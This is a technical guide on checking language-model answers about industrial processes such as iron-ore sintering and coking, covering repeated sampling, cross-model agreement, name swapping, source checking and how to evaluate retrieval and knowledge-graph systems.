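Suppose that an engineer asks ten times how many grams of non-methane hydrocarbons a sinter plant emits per tonne, and gets these made-up answers:

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 11 grams | 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| About 50 grams | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| About 200 grams | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.03 |

The total would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A total of 1.03 means the model's answers are inconsistent, so the engineer shouldn't rely on any of the three figures, even the most common one, which may be wrong.

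Farquhar and colleagues scored semantic entropy by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.698 for a method that asked the model whether its own answer was true. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are now very old.

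The grouping step can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method flagged a correct answer because some samples gave an exact date and others only the year. A question with several valid answers also produces high entropy. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, which depends on the country. "Which VOC group is largest in sinter gas?" has the same problem.

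### Errors that repeat every time

If a model wrongly answers all ten times that a sinter plant keeps air out of the bed, the answers form one group with p = 1, and the entropy is 0. Ten correct answers would also score 0. A model that transfers a claim from a dominant process would probably produce this pattern, because the shared wording favours the same wrong answer on every run. Farquhar acknowledged the limit in an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

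*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same in all 15 further samples. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies between samples, and a wrong answer that never changes can't score higher than a right one.

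In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Repeated sampling would therefore catch a smaller share of the errors in larger models.

Estimates of how often a model repeats the same false answer differ widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a small Llama model gave identical output in all ten runs for about 12 percent of its hallucinations. Pawar and colleagues, whose models included GPT-5.4, found that all ten answers fell into one group for 39 to 99 percent of the questions a model hallucinated on, depending on the dataset. The 99 percent came from financial texts full of similar names and nearby figures. Of their tests, this one is the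 closest to confusing two related industrial processes.

Part of that 99 percent probably comes from crude grouping. Pawar and colleagues' software grouped answers by overall similarity, so two sentences that differed by one digit could count as the same. On the financial texts, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492 for GPT-5.4, but a version that measured degrees of similarity scored 0.750 on the same answers, so the answers must have varied in ways the grouping missed. Comparing the numbers themselves is a better way to check emission figures.

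High agreement among a model's repeated answers can be nearly worthless as a sign of accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers, including some to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong in 52 percent of cases overall, and in 48 percent of cases where at least 80 percent of its samples agreed.

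In a smaller check on 48 of the questions, Claude Opus 4.7's error rate fell from 42 to 36 percent with strong agreement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 37 to 20 percent. Agreement is evidently more useful to an evaluator for some models than for others.

Some of the agreement between answers in a multiple-choice test comes from a tendency to choose certain letters. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy dropped from 50 to 29 percent, although the size of the drop is uncertain because the sample is small. Open-ended questions avoid this problem because they have no option letters.

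Rewording the question is a tougher test than repeating it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) divide wrong answers into those that some rewording corrects and those that no rewording corrects. The classification stabilised after about ten rewordings. They call the second class "confabulations", confusingly, since Farquhar and colleagues use that word for answers that change arbitrarily. Without a key, an engineer can't tell which rewording produced the right answer, but a change in the answer is a reason to investigate further.

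### When several models agree

A second model might not make the same mistake. In one comparison by Tan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

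The two findings are compatible. The 9.6 percent is a share of all questions on which Qwen repeated an error, including those Llama answered correctly. The 60 percent covers only questions that both models got wrong. A second model will often answer correctly where the first made an error, but when it is also wrong, it tends to make the same mistake.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

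false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims and ρ is 0.3, then:

0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.088

The second model would object to just over half of the first one's errors. With no correlation, it would object to 80 percent.

Choosing a model from another family does little to reduce false agreement. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement dropped only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. In another, false agreement rose slightly. Up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

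Taking a majority vote among many models has mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without web access. On the multiple-choice questions, the majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Their conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and would be a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model was best.

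In Su and colleagues' comparison, all eight general models named benzene or other aromatics as sintering emissions. The models could have agreed because the answer was right or because they had all picked it up from text about coking. Measurements of sinter gas support the answer, whereas the same answer from a ninth model would not have settled the question.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, since two contradictory answers can't both be right. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that a second model's disagreement can identify errors even when the models are the same size. But when the checking model was barely more capable than the one it checked, the AUROC was 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from chance.

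Gorbett and colleagues also test models on opposite claims. An evaluator could ask in separate conversations whether "Air passes through the bed of a sinter plant" and "No air passes through the bed of a sinter plant" are true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The test exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the errors in which two models accepted the same false claim. It doesn't detect the error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, as a model that had confused sintering with coking would.

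### Stated confidence

Asking a model how confident it is takes only one more question, but the reply is a weak guide to whether its answer is correct. Ding compared GPT-4.1-mini's confidence ratings with its accuracy on 50 science questions. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.21 with accuracy, compared with 0.31 for agreement between repeated answers, but the sample was too small to show which was better. The software could read a rating for only 39 of the questions. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) describes stated confidence as severely miscalibrated, because models often express high confidence in wrong answers.

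Asking a model whether its own answer is correct can still help detect errors that it repeats. Tan and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to "True" when asked this. On these self-consistent errors, that probability had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, which is poor but better than that of semantic entropy. Most chat apps don't display such probabilities, so ordinary users would have to rely on the model's written reply.

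Kim, Gal and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the detectors flagged answers that openly expressed uncertainty more readily than confident errors. An explicit "I'm not sure" deserves attention, but a reader can notice it without special software.

### How well people spot errors

Steyvers and colleagues found that fluent answers easily mislead non-experts. In Manrique and colleagues' test, models whose answers were rated more relevant to the question tended to be rated less correct (a correlation of −0.46). Language models gave both ratings, so the result doesn't measure how many people the answers would fool.

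Expertise doesn't help if the expert doesn't check the answer. Manrique and colleagues note that lawyers and judges in several countries have pasted references to non-existent laws and cases into their documents. They also cite a blinded study in which sixteen American law professors preferred models' short answers to those of their peers. The professors may have been right to prefer them, but the preference doesn't show how many errors they noticed.

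None of these studies measures how many false statements an engineer would catch in a fluent answer about a process. An evaluator could measure this by taking 20 correct answers and, in ten of them, replacing one fact with the equivalent fact about a related process. Sintering specialists and engineers from other fields would then mark anything they thought was false. The evaluator should also count false alarms, because a reader who marks everything will catch all ten errors.

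### Swapping the process name

Repeated sampling won't detect a generic summary, because a model can produce the same vague and true statements every time. A reader can instead replace the name of the process with that of a related one and ask whether the text would still be true. Take this made-up answer:

"Sintering emits a range of volatile organic compounds. The amounts depend on the raw materials and operating conditions. Much of the vapour comes from the coke breeze as the bed heats up."

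Only the third sentence is specific to sintering. If "sintering" is replaced with "coking", the first two sentences are still true, but the third is false because a coke oven has no bed of ore and coke breeze.

A sentence that is still true after the swap can be useful. Coke and sinter both go to the blast furnace, for example, and saying so fully answers a question about where sinter goes next. The reader therefore also has to check whether these sentences answer the question.

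Swapping the process name can also reveal that a model has taken a claim from a different process. "The plant keeps air out" is false of sintering but true of by-product coking. An engineer who knows coking but not sintering could notice that an answer about sintering reads like a description of their own coke ovens and therefore needs checking.

None of the studies described here tested the name swap, so its error rate is unknown. A chat model can swap the names, but if it confuses the two processes, it may also misjudge which sentences are still true after the swap.

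### Opening the sources

Tracing a claim to a document is the most reliable check and usually the slowest. For each claim that matters, the reader should:

1. Find the cited document and confirm that it exists.
2. Locate the exact claim, including its unit. Searching for the digits isn't enough, as the two versions of Chat-ISV's chloromethane figure show.
3. Confirm that the passage is about the same process, the same type of plant and similar conditions.
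4. If the passage takes the claim from an earlier source, open that source too.

The first step alone would catch many errors. In Manrique and colleagues' test, only about half of the laws and other legal rules that models cited were correct. The rest either didn't exist or were wrong for the question. A wrong citation to a real document is harder to catch because it passes the first step.

Chat-ISV's figure of 11.14 grams of hydrocarbons per tonne would pass the first two steps but fail the third, because it comes from a laboratory sinter cup, not a working plant. The claim that PVC in scrap causes a sinter plant's chlorine emissions would also fail the third step if the cited passage were about an electric-arc furnace.

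When an answer has no citations, the reader can search for the claim independently. Asking the model for a source afterwards may produce a reference that only sounds suitable. Failing to find a source is a good reason not to act on a claim, though it doesn't prove the claim is false.

Sensor readings can replace documents for checking advice about a running machine. *A Semantic Evaluation Approach for Improving the Reliability of LLM Outputs* (2026) presents software that compares a model's recommendations with observations from computer-controlled cutting machines and labels each recommendation consistent, contradictory or borderline. The test used sentences written for the purpose, so the results don't show how many errors the software would catch in a factory.

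### Choosing a check

| Check | Cross-process transfer | Invented cause | Generic summary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Misses it if every answer repeats it | Can catch a cause that changes between runs | Misses it | About ten more answers, plus grouping |
| Second model | Catches it if the second model knows better | Catches it if the second model knows better | May supply the missing detail | One more answer, plus a comparison |
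| Opposite claims | Catches only contradictions | Catches only contradictions | Misses it | Two short questions per claim |
| Stated confidence | Weak | Weak | Weak | One more question |
| Name swap | Can reveal it to a reader who knows the related process | Can reveal a cause borrowed from that process | Best choice | A few minutes of reading |
| Source check | Best choice | Best choice | Misses it, because vague claims are easy to support | The most time, and access to papers |

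Grouping the answers can take many tests. In Farquhar and colleagues' method, software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and tests whether each implies the other. Ten answers need 18 such tests if they all agree and 90 if they all differ. A person can group short answers or single numbers by eye.

An engineer with little time could start with the name swap and ask the question again in a few different wordings, then check sources only for the claims that would change a decision. Checking in a textbook whether a sinter bed needs air takes only a minute, but an emission factor may have to be traced to the one laboratory that measured it.

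## Testing whether retrieval reduces the errors

Retrieval grounding searches for sources before the model replies, not afterwards as a reader checking the answer would. Software looks through a collection of documents for passages that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can take the answer from them instead of relying on its training. This should help most with facts that few documents contain, such as emission factors. But it depends on finding the right passage, and a passage about coking can look very much like one about sintering.

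### From documents to a cited answer

Most retrieval systems follow the same five steps:

1. Software splits each document into short passages, called chunks. Neighbouring chunks usually overlap, so that a sentence at a boundary stays whole in at least one of them.
2. When a user asks a question, the software searches the chunks by keyword, by meaning or by both.
3. It ranks the results, sometimes with a second, slower check, and keeps the best few.
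4. It places them in the prompt with the question, a label for each source and instructions on how to use them.
5. The model writes an answer that cites the labels, so that a reader can open the passage behind each claim.

Keyword search favours chunks that share the question's rarer words. It works well for exact names and formulas, but badly when the question and the document use different terms. Search by meaning relies on an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between a question q and a chunk v is the cosine of the angle between them:

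similarity = (q · v) ÷ (|q| × |v|)

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If the question's vector is (3, 4) and a chunk's is (4, 3), their similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. If the chunk's vector is (4, −3), the similarity is 0. A high similarity doesn't guarantee that the chunk is about the right process. Descriptions of two units in the same steelworks share much of their vocabulary, so their vectors are likely to be close.

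Splitting can make this worse. Suppose a manual has the heading "By-product coke ovens" and, a page later, the sentence "The plant keeps air out". If the heading falls in a different chunk, neither the search software nor the model has the information to identify the plant. Attaching the document's title and subject to every chunk partly solves this problem. *A Domain-Aware Pipeline for Structured Extraction and Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Iorsh, Kapitonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this to answer questions from papers on superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough.

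Prompt instructions also vary. *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools* (Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for a detergent factory in which the model was told not to respond if the passages lacked relevant information. Other systems let the model add information from its training. An evaluator has to find out which rule applies, because it determines what counts as a good answer when the search fails.

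### Five versions of the same test

To see whether retrieval helps, and why, the evaluator can put the same questions to the same model under five conditions. For the question "What part does air play inside the material as it heats in iron-ore sintering?", they could be:

| Condition | What the prompt adds to the question |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | Nothing |
| Correct passage | A passage chosen by hand: fans draw air through the bed, where it burns the coke breeze |
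| Real retriever | Whatever the system finds |
| Related process | A passage on by-product coking: the oven keeps air out |
| Irrelevant passage | A passage of similar length on painting steel sheet |

Each useful comparison isolates something different:

- **Closed-book and correct passage:** how much a perfect search could help. If the model still gets a question wrong with the correct passage in front of it, it has failed to use the passage, or the question or key is faulty.
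- **Correct passage and real retriever:** how many errors the search adds.
- **Closed-book and real retriever:** the net effect, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to install the system.
- **Closed-book and irrelevant passage:** whether the mere presence of a technical text changes the answers, for instance by making the model less willing to decline.
- **Related process and irrelevant passage:** whether text about coking causes transfers, over and above the distraction that any text might cause.

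Because every condition uses the same questions, the paired tests described earlier apply to each comparison. Web search has to be off except where it is the retriever under test, and every prompt that contains a passage should carry the same instructions. The evaluator needs to decide in advance what counts as a good answer when the question is about sintering but the passage is about coking or paint. The model should decline if it may answer only from the passage, but if it may use its own knowledge, a correct answer is better than declining. The answer "The plant keeps air out" counts as a transfer under either rule.

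Each pair of questions needs only two passages, fewer than the table suggests, because the correct passage for a sintering question is also the related-process passage for the matching coking question. It is also worth preparing a second version of each passage without the name of the process, since a model that ignores a passage labelled "coking" may still copy an unlabelled one. Passages can lose the name when software splits a document.

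If the real retriever does much worse than the hand-picked passage, the evaluator can narrow the search in stages to find out why. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) describes this method for company filings, comparing a search of the whole collection with a search of only the correct document, then of only the correct pages. A big improvement at the first stage means the retriever was choosing the wrong documents. A big improvement at the second means it was finding the right document but the wrong part of it.

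### Where the remaining errors come from

The total error rate with retrieval combines two situations:

E = h e<sub>1</sub> + (1 − h) e<sub>0</sub>

Here h is the hit rate, the share of questions for which the search finds a passage containing the answer. The error rate is e<sub>1</sub> when it does and e<sub>0</sub> when it doesn't. With a hit rate of 70 percent and error rates of 5 and 40 percent:

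E = 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.035 + 0.120 = 0.155

The model gets 15.5 percent of questions wrong, and the search had failed for more than three-quarters of those questions (12 percentage points). Improving the search would therefore reduce errors more than improving how the model reads passages. Raising the hit rate to 90 percent would cut the total to 8.5 percent, while eliminating every misreading of a correct passage would cut it only to 12 percent.

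Failed searches did not necessarily cause all 12 points. If the model gets 30 percent of questions wrong closed-book, and the missed questions are no harder than the rest, it would have made 9 points' worth of those errors anyway. The other 3 come from passages that misled it. When wrong passages do harm, there is also a hit rate below which the whole system is worse than no retrieval:

h = (0.40 − 0.30) ÷ (0.40 − 0.05) ≈ 0.29

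To measure h, someone has to read the retrieved passages, because a search can find the right document but miss the relevant passage, or return a passage with the right number for the wrong plant. The hand-picked condition gives an optimistic estimate of e<sub>1</sub>, because a real retriever usually returns other passages along with the correct one. It is therefore safer to calculate both error rates from the real-retriever run, after sorting its questions into hits and misses. Abstentions should be counted separately here too, since a system could bring e<sub>0</sub> close to zero by declining to answer whenever the search failed.

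### How often the search succeeds

A hit rate of 70 percent would be high compared with some published systems. In *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on manuals for a complex ship system built by the Italian company Fincantieri. They chose 25 troubleshooting procedures and wrote four versions of a question for each. When the question used the manual's own terms, the system retrieved four passages that included the correct one 41 percent of the time. Replacing the technical terms with looser synonyms reduced this to 19 percent. Rossi and colleagues blame the many similar procedures in the manuals, which often share symptoms such as a leak or a loose pipe.

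With the error rates from the example above, a hit rate of 41 percent would give a total error rate of about 26 percent, slightly better than closed-book. At 19 percent, the total would be about 33 percent, which is worse. People new to a process are the most likely to word a question loosely and the least able to spot a wrong answer.

The ship system's answers were better than its hit rates suggest. The researchers read the answers from the best of their three small models and found only 8 percent wrong when the question used the manual's terms and named the manual. This rose to 36 percent when the question lacked one of these, and to more than half when it lacked both. The answers were better partly because incomplete ones were counted separately, and partly because a similar procedure may contain many of the right steps, so retrieving the wrong one can still help. This is less likely to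 help with sintering and coking, where the facts that matter are the ones that differ.

Finding the right document is easier than finding the right passage in it. Iorsh and colleagues compared four search methods on 100 questions about superconductors. The best method ranked the correct paper in its top five results for 47 percent of questions, but no method ranked the passage with the answer in its top ten for more than 23 percent.

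Plain keyword search was the best method for finding papers, mostly because 33 of the questions asked for the transition temperature of a named material. A chemical formula is an excellent keyword, much better than a word with two meanings, such as "sintering". Keyword search found the paper for 67 percent of those 33 questions, but for only 7 percent of the questions about groups of materials or temperature thresholds. Searching by both keywords and meaning raised that 7 percent to 29 percent.

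Retrieving more passages won't necessarily reduce errors. *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025) compares 24 retrieval set-ups. The average share of correct answers was 0.67 with three passages and 0.68 with seven, a difference well within what chance could produce. The choice of search method did make a significant difference.

### Comparisons with and without retrieval

*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better-controlled comparisons, run by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the chip company NVIDIA. They used 250 expert-written questions on inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other devices crush a small capsule of fuel until it fuses. They asked the same questions without retrieved evidence and with evidence from two agents that search the literature, and the same three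 model judges scored every answer out of 100.

| Model | Closed-book | First search agent | Second search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

Retrieval clearly helped Gemma 4, a smaller open model, which made serious physics errors less often. GPT-5.4's gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Even with retrieval, Gemma 4 scored about 14 points lower than GPT-5.4 did without it. Of the comparisons here, this is the closest to a chat model with web search, although an agent that gathers evidence from papers differs from a chat app's search feature.

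Radha and colleagues suggest that retrieval helps when it supplies facts the model lacks, and that GPT-5.4 lacked fewer of them. That is plausible, but they did not include a run with the correct passages supplied by hand, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-5.4 already had the facts or the agents failed to find the ones it lacked. About half the questions also asked for a calculation or derivation, where a passage may not help much.

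*CORTEX* (2026) includes that missing condition, though its questions aren't industrial. Many require the model to link two documents from a pool of 6,000. On these, GPT-5.4 scored 47.2 percent closed-book and 96.1 percent with both correct documents in the prompt. Finding the documents was harder than reading them. A single search raised scores by 0.3 to 37.6 points, depending on the model. Compared with a single search, repeated searching raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by a further 24.9 points but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 13.2.

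GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing from retrieval in one study but had 49 points to gain in the other, most likely because the second set of questions depended more on particular documents. If so, retrieval should help little with a question about the air in a sinter bed, which a strong model can probably answer unaided, and much more with a question about an emission factor. A test that mixes the two kinds of question should report their results separately.

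The largest manufacturing comparison shows how easily a gain from the prompt can be mistaken for a gain from retrieval. *ManuRAG* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,515 questions from a manufacturing textbook. Scores are percentages that measure how closely the claims in each answer match the reference answer.

| Set-up | Multiple choice | Mathematics | Review questions |
|---|---|---|---|
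| No documents, plain prompt | 6.99 | 49.91 | 38.01 |
| No documents, step-by-step prompt | 78.58 | 56.22 | 40.47 |
| Text retrieval | 85.22 | 59.51 | 45.51 |
| Retrieval of text and images | 86.82 | 19.14 | 45.34 |

The multiple-choice score was 78 points higher in the third row than in the first, but retrieval does not explain most of that gain. Nearly all of it appears in the second row, where the model was told to reason step by step but had no documents. The score of 7 percent probably reflects the form of the answers more than ignorance of manufacturing.

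The fairer comparison, between the second and third rows, shows gains of 3 to 7 points. Some of this improvement may come from the prompt, because the retrieval prompts also told the model to act as a manufacturing expert and, for multiple choice, specified the form of the answer. The system also searched the same textbook that the questions came from, an advantage a real system wouldn't have. In the last row, a version that retrieved images as well as text scored 37 points lower on mathematics than the step-by-step prompt alone. GPT-4o is long out of date, so the design problems are more useful to readers than the scores.

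*Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models for Polymer-Composite Additive Manufacturing* (2026) reports "accuracy" of 75.5 percent with retrieval and 24.5 percent without. These figures add up to 100, as do those for relevance (90.8 and 9.2), so they are probably the shares of cases in which experts preferred one answer to the other. Experts can prefer the better of two wrong answers or the fuller of two right ones, which means the figures don't show how many errors retrieval removed.

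### Faithful answers and true answers

Developers of retrieval systems often report faithfulness, which is whether the retrieved passages support an answer. Faithfulness is easier to measure than truth, because a judge needs only the answer and the passages.

The results in *FactoryLLM* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) depend heavily on the measure used. The researchers built a system for comparing models on factory manuals. They asked three open models 30 questions about a self-driving factory vehicle and the software that manages a fleet of them, using about 600 pages of manuals. For each question, the system retrieved ten chunks of 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments), with an overlap of 200 tokens.

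| Measure | What it is meant to capture | Range across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Whether the answer as a whole traces back to the passages | 0.88–0.95 |
| Faithfulness | Whether the passages support each claim | 0.62–0.72 |
| Context precision | The share of retrieved passages that are relevant | 0.46–0.51 |
| Context recall | How much of the needed information the passages contain | 0.76–0.89 |

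On the stricter claim-by-claim measure, which averaged 0.66, about a third of the claims lacked support in the passages. An unsupported claim is a hallucination by the definition used here, so this result doesn't support the conclusion Pulse and colleagues draw from the groundedness scores, that the system prevents hallucination. The context precision scores mean that roughly half of what the search returned was not directly useful.

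These scores don't measure whether the answers were true, because the questions had no reference answers. They also can't be used to tell whether retrieval helped, because there was no closed-book run. The researchers define context recall by comparison with a reference answer, so it is unclear how they calculated it. In the one example they describe, a user asks which port some extra laser sensors plug into and which software parameter handles their data. The reported answer gives a connector and a menu procedure, both from the manuals. A menu procedure isn't a parameter, so the answer may have left out half of what the user asked for, even though it was grounded in the manuals.

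Iorsh and colleagues checked answers against a key. With one search method, their small model (Qwen2.5 7B) declined 84 of 100 questions and answered 16. All 16 answers were faithful to the retrieved passages, but only 4 were correct. The wrong answers came from genuine passages about a different sample, compound or physical transition.

One wrong answer, from a run with a different search method, closely resembles a cross-process transfer. The question asked for the temperature at which niobium diboride becomes a superconductor, which the answer key gives as 9.5 kelvin. The search ranked the right paper second, but the passage supplied to the model contained the figure 39.0 kelvin, and the model gave that as its answer. Iorsh and colleagues don't explain where the figure came from. It is the well-known transition temperature of magnesium diboride, a related compound that papers on niobium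 diboride would naturally mention for comparison.

Papers on sintering often compare it with coking, so a chunk from the right paper may contain a figure for the wrong process. A model can then give the coking figure in an answer about sintering, even if nothing in its training led it to confuse the two. A judge that sees only the passage and the answer could easily pass this error. The evaluator should therefore score retrieval answers against the same key as closed-book answers, and report faithfulness to the passage separately. The evaluator should also note answers that are true but unfaithful, because a reader who opens the cited passage won't find the claim there.

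### Incomplete passages

Many retrieved passages are on the right subject but don't answer the question. For example, someone might ask how much a working sinter plant emits when it burns coal, and the search might return the laboratory figure for coke powder. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Sufficient text can still be wrong, so sufficiency is a third property, separate from faithfulness and truth.

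The definition requires no answer key. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult cases. An evaluator could use a current model the same way to sort a large set of retrieved passages, then check a sample by hand.

Joren and colleagues found that models declined to answer less often with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 percent of questions without documents and 52 percent with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 percent to 18.6 percent, while GPT-4o's barely changed (34.4 to 31.2 percent). Many of the extra answers were right, but when the retrieved text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Newer models have since replaced these and may make this mistake less often.

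Because of this effect, an evaluator who reports only accuracy can miss a rise in false answers. Suppose that without retrieval, a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 70. With retrieval, it answers 50 correctly and 25 wrongly, and declines 25. Accuracy has more than doubled, but so has the number of false answers, which is a worse result for a company that installed the system to reduce them.

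A model that declined whenever the retrieved text was insufficient would withhold many correct answers. The models tested by Joren and colleagues still answered 35 to 62 percent of such questions correctly, mostly, the researchers believe, because they had learned the answer in training. Using both the sufficiency label and the model's stated confidence to decide when to decline worked better. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10 percent, depending on the model and on how often it was allowed to decline.

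Rossi and colleagues tested a harder case by removing the correct procedure from the collection. Between 52 and 72 percent of the best model's answers were then wrong, depending on how the question was worded. The model reused a procedure for another fault (much like a cross-process transfer), merged several procedures into one, or gave general advice that no operator could act on (a generic summary). An evaluator can copy this test by deleting the documents that answer a few of the questions and checking whether the system declines to answer them.

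### Passages that contradict usual practice

A model sometimes overrides the right passage even when it is in the prompt. Kourani and colleagues also measured whether an instruction could prevent this in their test of altered business processes, described earlier. Besides reversing the steps, they randomly shuffled the step names. They ran every description twice, once with their standard prompt and once with an added instruction to ignore background knowledge and rely entirely on the text.

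With the standard prompt in Kourani and colleagues' test, the ten models clearly reverted to the usual process in 27 of the 80 diagrams they made from altered descriptions. The strict instruction cut this to 13. When the models worked from records of each step instead of prose, the instruction cut reversions from 20 to 10. It roughly halved reversions in both cases, but its effect varied a good deal between models. The table gives average similarity to the supplied text without and with the instruction, where 1 is a full match.

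| Model | Unaltered text | Reversed | Shuffled | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.60 → 0.73 | 0.42 → 0.58 | 0.25 → 0.53 | 0.42 → 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.33 → 0.42 | 0.11 → 0.22 | 0.41 → 0.47 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.46 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.32 | 0.19 → 0.24 | 0.40 → 0.44 |

The last column can mislead because it includes unaltered descriptions. Kimi K2's average rose slightly, but the model became much worse at following the reversed descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score of the ten models on unaltered text with the standard prompt but one of the lowest on shuffled text, so a test using only unaltered text would have rated it too highly.

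These were business processes rather than physical ones. No real manual would have a customer receive an order confirmation before making an enquiry, so a model might reasonably treat that sequence as a mistake. A fairer test for industry would use real exceptions to the textbook account, such as the heat-recovery coke ovens that let in some air. The evaluator could give the model a passage about one of these ovens and ask whether it lets in air, since the usual textbook answer, "no", would be wrong.

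A strict instruction could also cause errors. If the search returns a passage about coking for a question about sintering, a model told to follow the text and ignore what it knows may answer with facts about coking. Kourani and colleagues always supplied the right description, so their results don't measure this risk. The evaluator should therefore test the instruction with the related-process passage as well as the correct one, because a retriever that finds the right passage only 41 percent of the time will usually supply a wrong one.

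## Testing whether domain constraints reduce the errors

A model can still misuse the better material that retrieval gives it. A domain constraint limits what the system may answer. Three kinds are common in industrial systems: knowledge graphs, rules or calculations, and a requirement to decline some questions. Developers also use further training on text from the field for the same purpose, although it sets no firm limit.

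| Constraint | Errors it can block | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | Transfers, if each fact is tied to the right process | Wrong links in the graph, and anything the model adds |
| Rule or calculation | Impossible values, and causes that can't operate in the process | Wrong values and causes that are possible |
| Required abstention | Guesses at facts the system can't find | Confident transfers and generic summaries |
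| Further training | Errors about facts that the training text repeats often | Errors about figures that appear once |

### How Chat-ISV is built

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as "sintering emits chloromethane". Software can retrieve just the links for sintering, whereas a similarity search may also return passages about coking.

Su and colleagues built Chat-ISV's graph from 382 papers published between 1996 and 2025, in four steps:

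1. Software cut each paper into overlapping chunks of up to 2,000 characters.
2. A language model picked out nine types of entity, including processes, VOCs, control technologies and regulations, and 12 types of relation between them, such as "emits". It had to give source text and a confidence score for each.
3. Software merged different names for the same thing, such as "RTO" and "regenerative thermal oxidizer".
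4. The database stored each chunk as a node (a point in the graph) and linked it to every entity it mentions.

The finished graph has 27,180 nodes, of which 8,391 are chunks of text, and 81,779 links, of which 54,255 record only that a chunk mentions something. Those 54,255 links are the most useful part of the design for a sceptical reader, who can follow them from a fact back to its source passage.

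Chat-ISV answers a question in up to three tiers. It first turns the question into a graph query and retrieves the matching links with their source text. If that evidence is insufficient, it searches the papers by meaning. If that fails too, it searches Wikipedia and is supposed to mark any specialised claim it can't support as unresolved. Su and colleagues call the graph search "hard-constraint retrieval", but the facts still reach the model as text in a prompt, so the model can add to them or change a unit, as in any other retrieval system.

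### Isolated nodes and wrong links

An isolated node has no links, so a search that follows links can't reach it. In the first version of the graph, 57 percent of nodes were isolated. Telling the model to link things that appear near each other cut this to 49.88 percent, and rebuilding the graph around chunks cut it to 4.08 percent.

This describes only the graph. An entity now gets a link once a chunk mentions it, even if the graph contains nothing else about it. The rebuild also reduced the number of nodes for individual measurements from 45,662 to 1,103, largely by storing the values as properties of other nodes. Neither change makes a fact in the graph more accurate. Su and colleagues report no comparison of answers from before and after the rebuild.

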